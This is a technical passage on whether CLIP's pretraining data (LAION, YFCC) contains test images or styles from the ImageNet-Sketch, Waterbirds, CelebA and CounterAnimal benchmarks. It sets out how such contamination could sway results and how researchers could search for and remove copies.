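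Deleting the closest images lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on sketches and 3.4 points on renditions, but hardly changed accuracy on ordinary photos. The paper says the last version did worse on all six test sets, but its accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 44.0% to 44.4%. The deleted images mattered out of proportion to their number, since the researchers could remove the 100 million images least like the six test sets without lowering average accuracy.

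Similarity still explains only a small part of CLIP's success on sketches. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photos, would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's lead over that model fell from about 36 points to about 31 after the deletion.

However, the pruned data still contained many other sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, distinguishes the presence of test images or close matches from "domain contamination", the presence of other images in the same style. The researchers labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. By a strict count, the earlier pruning had removed only about a quarter of the renditions, leaving some 12 million.

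They then built a training set of 57 million images that the classifier labeled natural, and trained CLIP on it. The model did noticeably worse on renditions, and the researchers conclude that CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles comes largely from training on those styles. Removing near matches of the test images was evidently not enough to test whether CLIP can handle new styles.

For shortcuts like the one in Waterbirds, the counterpart of a missing style would be a missing combination, such as ducks on land. If LAION contains many photos of ducks on land, CLIP is less likely to rely on the water. Such photos are part of the web correlation that we want the benchmark to measure, so we shouldn't treat them as contamination.

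### What a seen photo would change in each benchmark

Waterbirds' composites are new to CLIP, apart from the few that appear as examples in papers and on websites. CLIP's pretraining data may include the original bird photo, the original scene or both, but only as separate images.

If CLIP was pretrained on a CUB photo, a caption such as "western grebe" would strengthen its recognition of that bird, which should help on either background. But CLIP might also learn to associate the bird with the lake in the original photo, which could make it less confident about the bird in a forest and widen the within-class gap. Pretraining on a Places photo could lower the score, because a model that recognizes a bamboo forest more easily may be influenced more by it.

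The invented model from earlier, with a background effect of 0.5 and an offset of 0.8, classifies 38% of waterbirds on land correctly, and this is its worst group. Suppose 5% of the birds come from photos in its pretraining data, and that this raises the class effect for them from 1 to 1.5. The 5% is an assumption, not an estimate for LAION. Accuracy on the waterbirds on land among them rises to 58%, but worst-group accuracy rises by only 1 point and the within-class gap shrinks by less than half a point. Even if the model got every bird from those photos right, worst-group accuracy would rise by only 3 points. Rewording the class descriptions changed the score for ViT-L/14 by much more than that.

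Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared Waterbirds and CelebA with LAION-400M, though they didn't count copies. In both datasets, CLIP was more accurate on images with a closer match in LAION. For CelebA, they tested gender classification, not hair color. The Waterbirds result could mean that similar training images help, but a composite with a clear, typical-looking bird would probably both have a closer match and be easier to classify. They didn't retrain CLIP to separate these explanations.

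CelebA's photos are unaltered apart from cropping, so CLIP may have seen the test images. The caption of a celebrity photo usually gives a name and perhaps an event, and seldom mentions hair color. Radford and colleagues found that their CLIP model picked the right name for a CelebA photo out of 100 celebrities 59% of the time. The model had therefore learned what these people look like, though it may not have seen those particular photos.

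Associating a photo with a celebrity's name could help CLIP classify hair color if other captions call that person blond. It could also cause errors, because celebrities dye their hair and CelebA labels each photo separately. A strong effect seems unlikely, but only 180 test images show blond men. If ten of them were copies of pretraining images and CLIP classified five more correctly as a result, accuracy on that group would rise by almost 3 points.

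Models trained on DataComp may be less affected, because its download tool blurs faces by default. The blur fades out at the edges of the face, so much of the hair may remain visible. The detector also misses some faces. In a sample of 3,293 images, it found every clearly visible face in about 91% of the images that had at least one.

Contamination is less of a concern for CounterAnimal. Wang and colleagues published the benchmark in 2024, three years after LAION-400M came out, and used the latest iNaturalist photos of each animal. Most of the photos are probably newer than the early CLIP models, though for rarely photographed animals the latest few hundred may go back years. Newer web datasets used to train later models could include the photos.

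### What can be checked today

LAION distributes links and captions, not images. In the LAION-5B documentation, Schuhmann et al. say they can't guarantee that the links will keep working and can't archive the images. As photos disappear from the web, it gets harder to find out which images a model was trained on. Girrbach et al. and Mayilvahanan et al. each obtained about 376 or 377 million images from LAION-400M, so even a complete search of either copy would miss several percent of the original data.

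LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in it. In 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs instead of 5.85 billion. A CUB photo found in Re-LAION-5B was probably in the original too, but one that is missing may still have been in the data used to train older models.

Within these limits, researchers could search LAION for the 5,794 birds in the CUB test set, the scenes behind them and the 19,962 CelebA test photos. They should search with the original bird and scene photos, because pasting a bird onto a scene changes the image too much for some detectors to match it. A copy detector could list candidates, face recognition could remove false matches from the CelebA list, and people could inspect the rest. The researchers should then report accuracy for each group with and without the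 confirmed copies, and the change in each within-class gap.

Removing copies from the test set shows only whether CLIP does better on those images. To learn whether the copies affected its answers to other images, researchers would have to delete the copies from the training data and retrain the model. This is practical for a small model, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 on 200 million images in several days with eight GPUs.

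OpenAI's original models are harder to check because their training data is unpublished. That data includes a filtered part of YFCC-100M, and OpenAI has released a list of about 15 million YFCC photos that it used in a separate experiment. One could search that list for the 218 Flickr photos that matched CUB. A photo on the list was quite likely in CLIP's training data too, but the search would not cover the rest of the 400 million pairs.
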